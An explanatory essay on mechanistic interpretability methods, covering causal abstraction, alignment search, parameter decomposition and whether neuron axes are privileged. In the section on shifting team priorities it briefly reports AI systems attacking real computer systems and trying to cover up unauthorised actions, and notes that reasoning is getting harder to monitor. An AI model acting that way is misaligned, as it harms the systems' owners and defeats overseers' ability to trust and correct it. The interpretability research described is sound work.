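Two research programmes identify a network's parts by their causal role. Causal abstraction starts from a guess about the algorithm a network carries out, and looks for something in the network that plays the role of each variable. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into pieces, most of which a researcher can remove on any given input without changing the output. With neurons and sparse autoencoders, researchers instead settle on the parts first and then test what each one does. The architecture determines the neurons, and a sparse autoencoder finds its directions by searching for a short way to rewrite activations.

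### Swapping one variable

Atticus Geiger and colleagues turned causal abstraction into a practical method for neural networks. One of their test cases is a task about matching pairs, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses it too. A network receives two pairs of items and has to answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

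One algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. L is true if the first two items are the same, R is true if the last two are the same, and the output is "yes" if L and R are equal. Another algorithm copies the first item into a variable and does all the comparing at the end. Both give the right answer on every input, so nobody can tell from a network's answers alone which one it uses. An experiment that changes one variable in the middle of the computation can help tell them apart, because the two algorithms have different intermediate variables.

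With letters as items, the test for L goes as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as A A B C. L is true and R is false, so the output is "no".
2. Choose a source input, such as D E F F. L is false and R is true, so the output is again "no".
3. In the algorithm, give the base the source's value of L. Now L and R are both false, and the output becomes "yes".
4. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the part that might carry L. Then run it on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded activations, and let the later layers finish.
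5. Check whether the network's output is also "yes".

Step 4 is an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

This is a more demanding test than ablation. Removing a part shows what the network loses, whereas here the algorithm predicts a particular new answer that the network gives for neither input alone. The copied activations also come from a real input, unlike the vectors Hewitt found by search. The result can still be artificial, because the copied activations and the ones left in place may form a combination that no input produces.

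### Learning a rotation

Step 4 requires a choice of part. Early work on causal abstraction used groups of neurons, which fails if the network spreads a variable over neurons that also carry other variables. Suppose that L and R are 1 for true and −1 for false, and that a layer has two neurons with the activations

h₁ = (L − R)/√2

h₂ = (L + R)/√2

The later layers output "yes" if h₂ is further from zero than h₁, and "no" otherwise. This network solves the task perfectly.

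| | L | R | (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | −1 | (1.41, 0) | no |
| Source | −1 | 1 | (−1.41, 0) | no |
| Base with the source's L | −1 | −1 | (0, −1.41) | yes |

Copying the first neuron's activation from the source to the base gives (−1.41, 0), and copying the second gives (1.41, 0). Copying both makes the base's activations the same as the source's. The output is "no" in all three cases, though the algorithm predicts "yes". Over all sixteen combinations of L and R in the two inputs, each of these swaps gives the output the algorithm predicts half of the time, which is no better than chance.

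Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

b = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ shows that a equals L and b equals R. In the new coordinates, the base is (1, −1) and the source is (−1, 1). Copying only a from the source into the base gives (−1, −1), which rotates back to (0, −1.41), and the network outputs "yes". The swap agrees with the algorithm in all sixteen cases. The layer therefore carries L exactly, although no single neuron does, and neither do the two neurons as a group.

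In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates the variable may occupy. For each pair of inputs, a program computes

h′ = Qᵀ(D Q h_source + (I − D) Q h_base)

Q is the rotation, and D is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The formula rotates both activation vectors, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. The network then continues from h′. Training adjusts Q, but not the network, to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The final score is computed on pairs not used in training.

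When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, groups of unrotated neurons generally scored worst. Rotations recovered L and R better, though much less well in the third layer than in the first two.

Like network dissection, the method finds only what someone thought to look for, because a researcher has to write down the algorithm first. A good score also doesn't show that the algorithm is the only one that fits. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and others in which many different algorithms align with the same network.

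### Maps that are too flexible

The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function from activations to new coordinates, including nonlinear functions as well as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on this function, which they call the alignment map, almost any network aligns perfectly with almost any algorithm for its task.

The proof assumes that every input leaves a different pattern of activations in each layer, so the pattern identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can use the pattern to look up the input, compute L, and put the result in its own coordinate, even if the network never computes L. After a swap, the map has to return a pattern from which the later layers produce the predicted output, and the proof assumes that such a pattern always exists.

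Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, using small reversible neural networks, to see whether this happens in practice. On the matching task, the scores became nearly perfect in all three layers. A researcher using only rotations might have concluded that L and R were hard to find in the third layer, but the difficulty depended on the map. With the most complex maps, even a network with random, untrained weights scored over 80%.

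They then turned to language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a text that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. Those models have random weights, so the alignment reflects the maps rather than anything the models had learned. The maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with fully trained models too small to have learned the task.

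One reply is that the theorem only shows that a perfect map exists. Building such a map would require exact knowledge of the network and of every input, and it might be impossible to learn one from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their experiments, the algorithm that copies the first item stayed at about 50% with every map they tried, probably because the maps were too small. But the high scores for untrained networks were on inputs that were not used to train the maps, so the problem also occurs in practice.

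A better reply is to restrict the maps, and Sutter and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply to rotations. Their results for the 410-million-parameter model show why this helps. The model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Rotations' scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once training was complete, so they depended on what the model had learned.

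The restriction to rotations still needs a justification. If networks store some variables in a curved way, rotations will miss them, and there is no agreed rule for how much more flexibility to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. This is some evidence that rotations suffice in practice for large language models, but it is weakened by the fact that most researchers had searched with linear methods. Even rotations sometimes score above chance on random networks, so experiments should include an untrained network for comparison.

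### Features that do not fit into one dictionary

Parameter decomposition needs no algorithm written in advance. Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop it, has argued that a list of features for a layer's activations may be the wrong thing to look for, even if every feature is a direction.

His example is a language model with directions for a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space, which also has directions for attributes such as furriness and size. Some of the model's circuits look up facts about elephants by reading the elephant direction. Others read the furriness direction to work out that an animal may be bad for people with allergies. The model uses both kinds of feature, but no single dictionary can contain both with the right strengths.

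A two-dimensional version shows why. Let "large" be (1, 0), "furry" be (0, 1) and "bear" be (1, 1). When the model reads about a bear, the activations are (1, 1). A dictionary can describe them as "bear" alone or as "large" plus "furry". If it includes all three features at full strength, they add up to (2, 2), twice the actual activations. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but then the dictionary lists "bear" at 0.5 while a circuit for facts about bears reads it at 1.

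Using only animals or only attributes as the features doesn't help much. The circuit for allergies connects to hundreds of species in a diagram built from animals, and the circuit for elephants connects to all fifty attributes in a diagram built from attributes. Bushnaq concludes that researchers should find the circuits first and then see which directions each one reads and writes.

A critic can object that the attributes are the real units here, and that "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. In this scheme, the model couldn't represent an elephant without also representing its usual attributes. Bushnaq accepts that, but replies that the elephant direction is still special if circuits read it in particular. The critic thinks a unit must be able to vary independently of the others, while Bushnaq thinks it is enough that some later computation depends on it. The example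 is imaginary, so it shows only that a dictionary can fail in this way.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Bushnaq and others published two versions of parameter decomposition in 2025. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), split a network into components that each took up as much memory as the whole network. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), made the components much smaller. In 2026 Braun and colleagues introduced a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applied it to a complete language model.

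The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is one component, or strictly a subcomponent, since several terms can be grouped into a larger component. Given an input x, it multiplies u by the dot product of v and x and adds the result to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later work on the same approach, describes v as the direction a component reads and u as the direction it writes.

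Smolensky's law of lightning and thunder is a component of this kind. The four weights between its two neurons are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which form the matrix uvᵀ with u = (1, −1) and v = (0.5, 0.5). Given lightning, (1, 1), the component is active at strength 1 and outputs thunder, (1, −1). Given only thunder, its strength is 0, so removing it changes nothing. This piece of knowledge uses both neurons and every weight, yet it is a single part that someone could remove by itself.

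Neurons are also a special case, because a layer's input weights can be written as one component per neuron, where v is the neuron's list of input weights and u is its axis. Parameter decomposition could therefore return neurons if they gave the best description.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum. Braun and colleagues look for one with four properties:

- The components add up to the original weights. A remainder term makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
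- As few components as possible are necessary on any one input.
- The network gives nearly the same output when any combination of the unnecessary components is missing, wholly or in part.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

To estimate which components are necessary, they train a second network that gives every component a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. A program then multiplies each component by a number m between g and 1. If g is 1, the component has to stay. If g is 0, the program may keep it, weaken it or remove it. Training adjusts the components and their importances to minimize

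the change in the model's output + a penalty on Σ gᵖ

where p is a positive constant and the sum runs over components and tokens. An additional penalty falls on components that are necessary very often, which encourages the method to split up components with several jobs.

The third property most distinguishes this method from a search for any short list of components that reproduces the output. Suppose one component raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a weaker test would count them as unnecessary, but the stricter rule counts both as necessary because removing only one changes the score.

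Thousands of components have too many combinations to try them all, so SPD tried random ones. VPD also searches for the combinations that damage the output most, and trains the components so that these do less damage. This also limits how much the second network can achieve through its choice of components, which was the problem with flexible alignment maps. It can choose which components to keep, but the others may be restored at any strength, and all the components together must add up to the model's own weights.

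### What the components looked like

Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and then decomposed it. Their method could use up to 38,912 components for the 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers. It used about 10,000 across all the layers, fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, and on average 205 of them were necessary for a token. Llama 3.1 8B, in which Arora and colleagues traced neurons for cities and states, is about 120 times as large as this transformer.

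Many components had a role that a person could name. In one attention layer, a component was active on "and", "or", "but" and "&". Others were active on words for times such as "December", on the openings of scientific papers, or on the word "it". The component for "it" worked together with one for "is" and similar verbs to detect phrases such as "it is". In one test, a language model saw several texts that activated a component and one that didn't belong. It picked out the odd text about as well as it did for transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate what a layer computes.

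Other components had a clear job but no corresponding concept. One pair in the same layer directed attention to the preceding few tokens. The two components were necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Researchers had usually attributed this job to a single attention head, one of the units that work in parallel in an attention layer, but this pair did it across several heads. If the right parts are those with a distinct causal role, some of them won't match any concept that people use.

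The number of components also seems to depend less on the researcher's choices than the number of features in a dictionary does. When Braun and colleagues ran the method with half as many components as in the main run, or up to four times as many, between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in regular use. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given, and split broad ones into narrow ones. One would expect a stable count if the method found parts that were already there, though a bias in the method could also produce it.

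The components describe the model only approximately. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71, and all the components together, without the remainder, gave 2.72. Keeping only the necessary ones on each token raised the loss to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The third property held only partly. The divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 if they agree completely, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of unnecessary components and 25 after 160 steps, which means the output had broken down. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but such a large failure leaves doubt about whether the "unnecessary" components were doing nothing.

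In some decompositions, a component could also take part in two unrelated computations, one when its reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, as happens with gated neurons. Parts chosen by causal role can therefore be polysemantic too. The penalty on frequent components is meant to separate such computations. Braun and colleagues concede that it is a philosophical question whether large networks have true underlying mechanisms at all.

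### Anthropic's change of priorities

While these methods were developing, two of the largest interpretability teams moved away from trying to take whole networks apart. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced that they were turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later, in Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

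A higher-level description doesn't require a complete list of the lower-level parts. For example, the interchange intervention for L tests a claim about one variable without explaining the rest of the network.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so they are not evidence that a full decomposition is impossible. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that inspect activations could catch problems that never appear in the text.

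Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways. Some attacked real computer systems, and some tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what in the context led to a particular action and what the model was representing at the time. The model is often thousands of times larger than the one Braun and colleagues decomposed.

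## Whether the neuron axes are special

Distributed alignment search and parameter decomposition can both return parts that don't line up with any neuron. If every direction in a layer were as meaningful as a neuron's own axis, the division into neurons would have nothing to do with concepts. Researchers can test this by rotating a layer's axes and checking how the rotation affects its concept detectors.

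### What the nonlinearity permits

ReLU acts on each neuron's number separately, so for some changes of axes it matters whether ReLU is applied before or after the change. Swapping two neurons or doubling one neuron's weighted sum gives the same result in either order. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees does not, which is why ReLU made two different pictures look the same in the rotated code for cats and cars. Separate axes for cats and cars therefore help a network that has to distinguish such pictures.

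A network can also avoid losing information without giving each concept its own neuron. Suppose cats and cars each have a strength between 0 and 1. In the rotated code, the first neuron's weighted sum is then between −0.71 and 0.71, and the second's is between 0 and 1.41. Adding a bias of 1 to the first neuron shifts its range to 0.29 to 1.71. ReLU now changes nothing, and later layers can subtract the 1 again. Both neurons still respond to both concepts, and no information is lost. But ReLU then adds no nonlinearity, so whole layers are unlikely to work like this.

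*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that the optimal code gives each underlying variable its own neuron under three assumptions: these variables generate the inputs, only a few of them are active at a time, and neurons cannot have negative activations. If the layer has too few neurons for the variables, the code becomes distributed instead.

Training doesn't always reach an optimum, so real training may not find such a code. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) tested this on artificial data with 25 clusters, in which one part of each input identified the cluster and another part carried the information needed for the answer. Neurons came to specialize in single clusters. When the researchers randomized the direction of each active neuron's weight vector but kept its length, effectively no neuron met their threshold for specialization, so chance doesn't explain the result. But the researchers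 built the clusters into the data, and photographs and text aren't so neatly clustered.

### Random directions and rotated layers

The best-known evidence against neurons is a short experiment by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a single unit, they collected the images x with the highest values of

φ(x)·e

where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector and e is the unit's axis. They then replaced e with a random direction v and collected the top images again. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. They saw the same kind of likeness in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in the individual units.

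In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared individual units with random directions. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and rotated the axes at random, so that each new axis was a weighted sum of all 256 units, with weights typically about 0.06 in size. They labelled the new axes in the same way as the units and counted the different concepts for which the layer had a detector. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts than the original. With partial rotations, the loss grew with the size of the rotation.

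The rotation removed no information. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also tested whether a network can learn directly from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper ones, which raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. So the upper layers didn't need readable axes to classify scenes about as well, although training had produced such axes.

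The two groups reached opposite verdicts because they used different methods. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images with the highest activations and judged them by eye, while Bau and colleagues scored all activations above a threshold across the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues show a case in which both methods would have been right about the same direction. The top images for one rotated axis consistently showed heads, but over all the images that axis matched the labelled heads less well than the best single unit did.

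Top images probably look alike for almost any direction because similar pictures have similar activations. If a picture of a spaniel on grass has the highest value along some direction, other pictures of spaniels on grass will have values nearly as high. The resemblance therefore shows only that the layer puts similar pictures near one another, not that the network uses the direction for anything. Szegedy and colleagues themselves noted that this kind of analysis doesn't explain how the layer behaves on the rest of its inputs.

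*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders got similar automated interpretability scores for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a high score isn't enough to show that a direction matters to the computation.

The rotation experiment is also limited because random directions are a weak baseline. If a network represents "bicycle" as the sum of three particular units, a random direction in 256 dimensions will almost certainly not match that sum, and neither will any of the three units alone. An 80% loss therefore shows that units are much better than typical directions, but not whether some other set of directions is better than the units.

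Zhou and colleagues also found that alignment can change while accuracy hardly does. Adding batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activations during training, raised an AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of concept detectors. They guessed that the standardization makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. They also tripled the width of the last convolutional layer, from 256 units to 768, in a version of AlexNet without its usual final layers. The wider network was about as accurate and had many more distinct detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more. These results roughly fit the idea that a layer aligns more of its concepts when it has enough neurons for them, though Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell whether the plateau came from a limit of the network or from the task needing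 no more concepts.

### The same question in language models

AlexNet is a small image classifier, and its results may not carry over to transformers. Arora and colleagues ran a comparison close to a rotation test in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to produce the correct verb form, for example "like" rather than "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They ranked the model's units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, set each of the others to its average value, and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained.

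Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Arora and colleagues think this is because the neurons, unlike the output coordinates, are a privileged basis. Some of the difference may come from an MLP layer's output having fewer coordinates than the layer has neurons, which means the comparison isn't a pure rotation. With a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely.

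Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines in their study of what neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B compute. Their descriptions of neurons need this comparison, as the image experiments did, because a short phrase may also fit the strong activations of a random direction. They conclude that neurons are meaningful units of computation in their own right.

Another of their results depends on the axes. On each pass through the model, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its expert layers, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. According to inneratom-ai, this means keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token. If those 4,096 activations were first rotated at random, the strongest 320 coordinates would typically carry only about 38% of the vector's squared length, however concentrated the vector was before. Zeroing the rest would remove most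 of the squared length and probably raise the loss far more.

So the neuron axes are unusual in this model, at least in that its activity is concentrated on a few of them. This doesn't show that individual neurons match concepts, because a neuron that is rarely active could still respond to two unrelated things.

Learned directions are tougher competition than random ones. Transcoders can choose any directions that help them approximate an MLP layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of the features they choose are "neurons in disguise". The disguise comes from the gate. For a strongly active gated neuron, SiLU(g·x) is close to g·x, so its activation is approximately

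(g·x)(u·x) = ¼[((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²]

The positive pole of the neuron therefore responds mainly to the sum of its two input vectors, g and u, and the negative pole to their difference. Comparing a transcoder's direction with g alone would show only a partial match. If g and u are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between g and the sum is 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Splitting each neuron by sign and comparing the transcoder's direction with the sum for the positive pole and the difference for the negative pole makes the resemblance visible.

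This is better evidence for neurons than the finding that they outperform random directions, because nothing forces a transcoder's features to align with the neuron axes. The evidence applies to many features but not all, since a feature that combines several neurons would have no counterpart among the poles.

### Principal components

Methods simpler than a transcoder can also do better than chance. Principal components are directions computed from how a layer's activations vary over a set of inputs. The first is the direction in which the activations vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest variation among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

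*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares individual neurons with principal components in an AlexNet trained on photographs of objects. The most important components accounted for more of the variation than the most important neurons, and in most layers removing those components also reduced accuracy more. To test which were easier to understand, a user study asked participants to distinguish a sequence of pictures that changed coherently from left to right from a random sequence. The project page, which shows results for 22 participants, reports that they did better on average with components than with neurons in every layer. The gap was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

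The result for variation is true by construction, because no set of ten directions can account for more variation than the first ten principal components. It is also weak evidence about concepts. Suppose that, in the unrotated code for cats and cars, half the pictures contain a cat, (1, 0), and the other half a car, (0, 1). Each neuron matches one concept perfectly but accounts for only half of the variation. The first principal component, (0.71, −0.71), is positive for cats and negative for cars, and it accounts for all of the variation.

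The user study and the loss of accuracy are better evidence, because either could have failed to favour components. Dey and colleagues could be right about both results without contradicting Bau and colleagues, since AlexNet's neurons may be much more readable than random directions but less readable than the directions in which the activations vary most.

But *Autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that only roughly the first 30 of 2,048 principal components in a language model's layer tended to be highly interpretable, and that the rest were not noticeably more interpretable than neurons. A concept that appears in one text in ten thousand contributes very little variation, so it is unlikely to get a principal component of its own. Principal components summarize the broadest contrasts in a layer well, but they seem no better than neurons as a list of its parts.

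### Coordinates that carry over between layers

A neuron's axis exists only within its own layer, so the twelfth neuron of one layer doesn't correspond to the twelfth neuron of the next. But the neurons' output vectors all go into the same residual stream. If a direction in the stream meant one thing after layer 10 and something else after layer 20, a person would have to learn again how to interpret neurons at every layer. This worry was one reason researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons.

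Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A neuron that adds "John" in one layer can then be compared directly with one that adds "John" ten layers later.

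This makes neurons easier to use, but it is not evidence that they are better than other directions, because the stability is a property of the residual stream. If two output vectors keep their meanings from layer to layer and their effects add, any mixture of the two also keeps its meaning.

The individual axes of the residual stream appear to matter very little. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes moving vectors between different language models. In one example, a model reads "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". The researchers replace its vector for "Germany" with another model's vector for "France", after rotating that vector and multiplying it by a constant, and the answer changes to "Paris". Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the replacement vector came from the same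 model. More flexible maps rarely did better than a rotation. The models evidently arrange such facts in similar ways but with their axes pointing in different directions, as one would expect if the axes have no special role.

### Networks designed to have readable neurons

If the architecture only encourages alignment, a different architecture might encourage it more. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2022 with the softmax linear unit, a nonlinearity that makes the neurons of a layer compete. If the weighted sums of the neurons are z₁, z₂ and so on, the activation of neuron i is

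zᵢ · e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax across the layer, shrinks a feature more when it is spread over several neurons. In a layer of four neurons, a feature of length 4 that lies along one neuron gives inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) and activations of about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), so it keeps nearly all of its length. If the feature is spread evenly, the inputs are (2, 2, 2, 2) and the activations are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which have a length of 1, so it loses three quarters of its length.

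More neurons became readable, but the models got worse at predicting text. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalization step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. But this step can also restore a weak pattern to full strength, so a network can keep its spread-out features at low activations, where people who look at a neuron's strongest examples won't see them. The researchers acknowledged that the new unit might make some features easier to read by hiding others.

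Models performed worse when a new nonlinearity made it harder to spread features across neurons, and they recovered the lost performance once they had a way around this. This suggests that ordinary language models get some benefit from features that don't lie along neurons, but it doesn't prove it, because a new nonlinearity can also make training harder for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons instead of their activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights held at exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each simple task they chose, the researchers removed every unit the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding ones in ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuit for closing a string in computer code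 had 12 units and 9 connections. Some neurons had simple roles, such as tracking how deeply lists were nested. The researchers could also use what they understood about a circuit to devise inputs that fooled the model.

In these models, the coordinates of the residual stream also often corresponded to natural concepts, probably because most of the models' weights are zero. One can rotate an ordinary model's stream and adjust the weights to compensate, but rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros fills it with nonzero numbers. Limiting the number of nonzero weights therefore makes the stream's axes special too, even though no nonlinearity acts on them.

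For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model more readable but less capable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains that larger models improve this tradeoff, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In a post about the work, one of them calls such models extremely expensive to train and deploy, and thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever build a leading model this way. They have preliminary results on a cheaper use, in which a sparse model serves as a readable stand-in for an existing ordinary one.

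Small circuits can also mislead, because pruning might assemble a circuit that can do the task but isn't how the full model does it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that similar pruning methods have found parts that perform well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights, and reports evidence that the problem occurs in weight-sparse models. A related problem is that a component may do one thing in a chosen task and something else elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this by studying single weights over all the training data.

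These experiments show that a language model can have neurons and circuits that people can follow, but not that ordinary models do. If anything, the loss of capability indicates that ordinary models use their extra connections, so anyone trying to understand an ordinary model would have to understand those too.

Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is more encouraging in this respect, because his changes weren't meant to make the network readable. When he and his colleagues first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He now blames weak tools and the architecture, which he thinks overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network with later improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Retraining alone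 wasn't enough, because the original architecture still had messy deep layers when retrained.

Zhou and colleagues' results partly support him. In their comparison, InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) had fewer distinct concept detectors than the later architectures ResNet and DenseNet. But VGG, which is about as old as InceptionV1, had the highest share of units with a concept of their own, and batch normalization, which engineers also introduced to improve training, reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet. So an improvement to learning can make neurons either easier or harder to read.

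Counting interpretable neurons has the same weakness as the top-image evidence from 2013, because random directions might also do well. Rotating the retrained layer and judging the new axes by the same standard would show how much of the 99% is due to the neurons themselves. Cammarata's result does show that a network of InceptionV1's size, trained on the same pictures, can be readable. This undermines the earlier view that the hard-to-read neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were a sign of what any network does when it runs short of neurons.

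He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for particular cars. This seems to conflict with *Complete or Sparse*, in which a layer with too few neurons develops a distributed code. The two are compatible if the small networks don't distinguish between kinds of car. The theory assumes that the code has to preserve a fixed set of variables, but a classifier can drop any distinction that doesn't help it enough with its task.

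## How many unrelated things one neuron represents

Published estimates of the share of neurons that a person can make sense of range from about 2% to well over 90%. The studies differ in the networks they use, how they find out what a neuron responds to, which activations they include, and who judges whether two things are related.

### The strongest examples

The simplest way to find out what a neuron represents is to run many texts or pictures through the network, list the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the language model that Google released in 2018. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates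 and described historical events. The sentences from novels that most activated it described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

Each collection by itself suggested a clear meaning. The researchers studied 25 neurons this way and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences for neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions.

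As with top images, the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble one another because similar inputs have similar vectors. BERT's vectors for the four collections lie in different regions of the space, so the patterns differ between collections. Some meanings were shared between collections. In about 6% of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, along the neuron's axis in both the novels and one set of Wikipedia passages, which is roughly twice the rate expected by chance.

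Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of BERT's output vector for a sentence, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. Those coordinates are not a privileged basis, so it isn't surprising that random directions did just as well. The study is good evidence against trusting the top examples from one collection, but it provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

The problem with collections also affects newer work. testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used in its study of Qwen3.6, and would like the methods tested on nonsense, on prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

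### The rest of the range

Even with a good collection, the top examples cover only a small part of a neuron's activity. Network dissection, for example, uses the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead sorted all of a unit's nonzero activations into groups by strength and looked for the best description of each group. The kinds of label they got depended on the activation cut-off. In preliminary experiments, they found that image networks use several ranges of activation in their decisions, so a description of the strongest range can leave out something the network relies on.

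There is no obvious cutoff for how strongly a neuron must activate on an example for that example to count. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the word "Titanic", which makes up one token in 100,000, and below 1 everywhere else. If a researcher keeps the top 3% of activations, 2,999 of every 3,000 examples have nothing to do with the ship. If the researcher keeps every activation above half the maximum, all the examples are about the ship. The neuron therefore seems to represent many unrelated things or just one, depending on the cutoff. Cammarata thinks percentile cutoffs are more common because they are easier to think about, and he is somewhat against using one standard for all neurons.

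The choice also affects comparisons between neurons and learned dictionaries. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, researchers preferred dictionaries largely because their features scored higher than neurons on automated measures of interpretability. But dictionary training penalizes weak activations, while a neuron's weak activations stay in the sample. The same paper finds that a neuron's top activations are about as interpretable as a transcoder feature's, and that these top neuron activations account for most of the model's computation.

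### Formulas made of concepts

A single label cannot describe a neuron that responds to several things, so *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses logical formulas that join labelled concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It scores each formula with the overlap score from network dissection. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search keeps the ten best at each length and extends only those. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a method that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

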